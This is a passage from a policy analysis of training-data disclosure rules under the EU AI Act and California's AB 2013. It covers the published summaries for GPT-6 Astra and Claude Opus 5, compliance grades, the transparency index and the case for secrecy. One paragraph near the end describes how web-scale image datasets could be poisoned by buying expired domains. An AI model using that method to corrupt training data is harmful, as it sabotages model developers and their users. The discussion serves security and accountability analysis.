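| Synthetic data | Which models produced them |

To protect trade secrets, the Commission asks for more detail about some data sources than others. It asks for little about licensed data because the rightsholders already know about the deal, and it does not ask for the exact mix of sources. The last part of the template covers copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content.

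Bias is one of the Commission's reasons for requiring the summary, which is meant to help companies that build products on a model assess how diverse the data are and guard against discrimination. But the template has no field for bias tests, and providers need to describe the demographic or regional character of their data only where the information is "readily available", relevant and practicable. This makes the rule easiest to satisfy for companies that never collected the information, such as demographic counts of the people in their images. The template is stricter about scraped content, for which the Commission requests geographical, linguistic or demographic characteristics without that condition.

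If a company's image generator, trained on a billion photographs from its photo-storage customers, counts as a general-purpose model, the company could tick "1 million to 1 billion images" in its public summary, describe the content as photography and name the storage service as the source. It would not need to find out how many of the doctors in the photographs are women. If the company never put the generator on the market, it would not have to publish a summary, because the Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke (2026), exempts research on models before their release. A researcher can therefore present an influential unreleased model at a conference without publishing a summary.

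### What regulators can see, and the duty to look for bias

The AI Office can obtain more information than the public can. Annex XI of the Act lists the technical documentation that most providers of general-purpose models must keep for the Office, including how they obtained and selected their data and, where applicable, their methods for detecting identifiable biases. The Office can also run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, as Martino Lena notes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (2026). According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026. A provider's account of how it looked for bias can therefore reach a regulator without becoming public.

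Only providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit scoring and policing, have an explicit duty to examine their data for bias. Article 10 requires them to check training, validation and test data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to discrimination, and to take appropriate measures against any they find. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used. Authorities can demand the documentation and, where their work requires it, access to the datasets, but providers do not have to publish the results of their checks.

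Companies do not have to meet this duty yet because the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July 27, 2026, postponed it. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the date for systems in listed areas such as hiring moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The date for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates is August 2, 2028.

Even then, the duty will not let a company that builds on someone else's model examine all the data used to train it. Suppose a small firm adapts a general-purpose model to rank job applicants. It can examine the résumés it used for the adaptation, but not the trillions of words used to train the original model. For those, it will have the developer's summary, any further documentation the developer supplies, and its own tests of the finished tool.

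### Using sensitive data to detect bias

European companies that want to check for bias also need a legal basis for using sensitive information such as ethnicity. Before the Omnibus, the AI Act provided one only for developers of high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that a new Article 4a extends it to companies that develop or use other AI systems and models. They may process such data only when this is "strictly necessary" and synthetic or anonymized data would not suffice. They must also limit reuse of the data, keep it secure and delete it once they have corrected the bias. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities had urged that any extension stay narrow, according to the National Law Review.

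The photo company could probably now have employees label perceived ethnicity in a sample of its pictures, if it could show that nothing less would work, so it has one less excuse for not checking. But Article 4a permits such checks without requiring them, and the company would still lack reliable demographic labels for people it has never asked.

### California's AB 2013

AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers of generative AI that is publicly available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets covering twelve topics, according to a court ruling quoted in Chambers and Partners' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). The twelve topics, from section 3111 of the state's Civil Code, are:

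- the sources or owners of the datasets, and whether the developer bought or licensed them
- how the data serve the system's purpose
- the number of data points, which can be a range, and their types
- whether the data include material protected by copyright, trademark or patent
- whether they include personal information or aggregate consumer information
- any cleaning or other processing, and its purpose
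- when the data were collected and when the developer first used them
- any use of synthetic data

The item on data cleaning comes closest to covering bias. A developer whose nudity filter removed more pictures of women than of men would have to disclose the filter and its purpose, but not the imbalance it caused.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law in December 2025. Its complaint called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company argues that the law violates the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, which protect free speech, property and due process, among other rights. On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused a preliminary injunction because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California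 AI training data law* (2026) reports. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard arguments on November 18. The court had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). The law remains in force.

The first disclosures were brief. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes one short statement from Google that covers all the company's generative AI services, including Search, YouTube and Gemini. The paper calls this a "specification gap", a mismatch between what a transparency rule is meant to achieve and what companies must disclose to comply. Someone told only that the training data include text from the web cannot judge whether a model was trained on enough Arabic text to serve Arabic speakers.

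### Five questions for two published summaries

The table compares what readers can learn about possible bias from the EU summaries for two major commercial models. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers the first, and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) covers Claude Opus 5.

| Question | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
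| Which groups appear? | No groups named, though the images include people | No groups named, and no entry for demographic or regional characteristics |
| In what proportions? | Total sizes only: over 10 trillion tokens, over a billion images, and over a million hours each of audio and video | Total sizes only: over 10 trillion tokens and over a billion images |
| From which places and languages? | "Strong English coverage", with substantial amounts in EU and other languages; no countries named | Seven languages given as examples; websites from "a range of different countries" |
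| How did the company filter the data? | For quality, duplicates, safety, illegal content and personal information | "Active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking" to remove illegal content |
| What bias tests did it run? | None reported | None reported |

Companies' answers about language are the most informative, but they are still vague. Anthropic contrasts widely spoken languages, such as English and Chinese, with "comparably lower volumes" of others, such as Basque, Breton and Korean. Korean has about 80 million speakers and Breton perhaps a hundred thousand, so readers can't infer much about either from this grouping. Outsiders have sometimes produced more specific information without the company's help. Hayase and colleagues estimated that 39% of the data for GPT-4o's tokenizer was non-English, while OpenAI gives no percentage for GPT-6 Astra.

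Neither company reports how much data its filters removed or whether they affected some groups more than others. OpenAI writes that its measures against illegal content "may include" keyword rules and classifiers, so it is unclear which ones it used. It has measured and published the effects of filtering before, though. In 2022 it reported how its DALL·E 2 filters changed how often the words "woman" and "man" appeared in captions.

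Both companies also gave less information about scraped data than the template calls for. OpenAI describes the content's geographical and demographic characteristics only by listing kinds of material, such as scientific and government text. Anthropic writes in that section that its crawlers "may be exposed to" a wide variety of content. Each company describes types of website instead of naming the top domains.

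Smaller developers have sometimes volunteered more information. SpeakLeash, an open collaboration, used an optional field in the summary of its Bielik model to explain that the training data include text from Polish and EU legal and administrative websites and Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian.

The companies may have run bias tests that they left out of the summaries. Developers often report tests in a separate document called a system card or model card, and Anthropic links to its own, but these tests cover the finished model rather than the training data.

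### How well do companies comply?

Large developers published their summaries only as enforcement approached. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (December 2025) reported that GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral's newest models still had no meaningful summaries. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.5 is dated July 29, 2026, four days before the AI Office could start imposing fines.

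Blankvoort and colleagues found four summaries and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 model. They scored each against 242 criteria, giving full, half or no credit and more weight to the criteria they considered important. Each document received one score for transparency (whether the information was clear, complete, consistent and correct) and another for usefulness (whether people could find and understand it). Apertus, a public Swiss model, did best, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Phi-4 got 33% and 25%. In one field on data sources, Microsoft had answered that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

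Two of the researchers work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which has continued the count. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports mostly C grades for transparency and C-minus to D for usefulness. No provider had named the websites it crawled. Most also did not say which version of Common Crawl they had used, so outsiders could not look up which pages it contained. The lab's online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now covers 80 summaries and lists 46 models that appear to lack a required one. GPT-6 Astra has a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Claude Opus 5 has a C and a D+. The French developer Pleias received an A+ for both.

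Enforcement seems to have been much more effective at making companies publish summaries than at making those summaries detailed. The exact grades deserve less weight, because one researcher scored each of the first five summaries and another checked the result. The researchers therefore did not measure how closely two independent scorers would agree. They also could not compare the summaries with the actual data.

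A high grade can be misleading about bias, because a summary could earn an A+ without mentioning a bias test. Bria AI's image model got 100% for transparency about scraped data because the company reported training only on licensed images, for which the template requires little detail. Readers still learn little about who appears in those images.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) is the most recent edition of the index and covers much more than training data. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, based on one flagship model from each. Seven companies submitted their own transparency reports, and the researchers prepared the other six.

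The average score was 40 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies scored poorly on disclosing how they acquired their data and what the data contain. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* lists four topics on which the whole industry is "systemically opaque": training data, computing power, how people use the models and the effects on society.

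The average score was 37 in October 2023, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024). It rose to 58 in the 2024 edition and fell to 40 in 2025. The drop probably overstates the decline in disclosure. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the researchers changed the indicators for 2025 and made several of them harder to satisfy. They also added four companies, including the two that scored lowest. A fairer reading is that disclosure has not improved enough to keep up with a stricter standard. The 2025 index came out before AB 2013 took effect and before enforcement began in Europe, so the next edition will be a better test of whether the laws have changed anything.

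### From a list of sources to evidence of bias

In a brief supporting California, the Open Markets Institute and others argue that basic disclosures about training data can help identify bias. They can, but mainly because auditors can use them to decide where to look.

Suppose the photo company had instead scraped all its pictures of doctors from two stock-photo websites and named both. An auditor checks the sites and finds that women make up 20% of the doctors on the first and 50% on the second. If 90% of the company's pictures came from the first site, about 23% of the doctors in its dataset would be women (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 50). If 90% came from the second, 47% would be. The template does not require the company to disclose how much came from each site, so the auditor could conclude only that the share was between 20% and 50%. Even that range assumes that the company took a representative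 selection from each site and that its filters did not remove a larger proportion of one sex.

This is still far more than anyone can learn from "a wide variety of content". The list of top domains is probably the most useful part of the template for a bias auditor, who could sample the same websites and count the people there, but companies have been most reluctant to complete that part.

Naming a public dataset helps too, because other people may already have audited it. Udagawa and colleagues, for instance, measured how text in Common Crawl portrays different groups. OpenAI and Anthropic both name Common Crawl as a source, but neither says how much of its training data came from there or which pages passed its filters.

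To find out how a company's own dataset portrays people, someone with access has to count the people in it and publish the error rates. The company could do this for a sample without naming its sources. A bias audit is therefore a separate disclosure from a complete list of sources, and a company could have good reasons to withhold only one of them.

### The case for secrecy

The strongest argument against disclosure is commercial. In the complaint reported by Bloomberg Government, xAI called training datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public". Developers spend heavily to find and combine good data, and a rival that knew which data they used could skip much of that work. The Center for AI and Digital Policy objects in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that xAI is claiming trade-secret protection for material it obtained from other people. That objection is weaker than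 it sounds, because a selection of data can be valuable even when every item in it is public.

Bias statistics reveal very little about how to build a model. A competitor can't build a better image generator from knowing that 41% of the doctors in a dataset are women. The share of text in each language is more sensitive because developers adjust that mix to improve their models. Regulators could let companies report those shares as wide ranges, though the ranges would have to be narrower than the current size bands to be useful.

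Copyright is probably a large part of why companies are vague about their training data, although they seldom admit it. Publishers can use a list of scraped websites to work out whom to sue, and even a company that believes its copying was lawful would rather avoid a trial. But the AI Act requires the summary partly to help rightsholders enforce their rights, so fear of their claims is a poor reason for an exemption. That fear also gives companies no reason to withhold counts of men and women, because those counts don't identify copyrighted works.

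Privacy is a good reason to keep the photographs themselves closed, but not to withhold totals based on thousands of people.

Publishing a list of crawled websites also creates a security risk. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found in 2023 that they could have bought expired web domains and replaced the images at 0.01% of the links in LAION-400M for about $60. An attacker who knew which websites a developer planned to crawl again could try something similar. Developers could reduce the risk by publishing the list only after collecting the data, and demographic totals would not help an attacker.

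xAI's free-speech claim raises a different issue, whether a state may require such statements in the first place. California replies that AB 2013 covers ordinary commercial facts that help people choose between products, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). If the Ninth Circuit sides with xAI on this point, states in its region would also find it harder to require bias statistics.

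### Telling regulators more than the public

Companies could give the public a short summary of their training data and give regulators or vetted researchers the full record. This answers most of the arguments for secrecy, and EU law already does part of it by giving the AI Office access to technical documentation. According to Martino Lena, Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside leading AI companies.

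The public would still have to trust the regulator. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that companies increasingly share information in private, which it argues can't create the accountability that public disclosure does. Another problem, according to Martino Lena, is that regulators partly rely on the companies' own definitions of what is safe and when they have tested enough. She proposes a public list of such choices. Each company would have to disclose its choices but could still make them as it liked.

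The same approach would suit bias audits, whose results depend heavily on the auditor's choices. The photo company could state which groups it counted, whether it compared them with the workforce or with an even split, and how many labels people had checked. An inspector could then draw a random sample of the photographs, check the labels in confidence and publish each group's corrected share with its margin of error. Competitors would not learn where the photographs came from, and customers' pictures would stay private. Neither the AI Act nor AB 2013 requires this for a general-purpose model.
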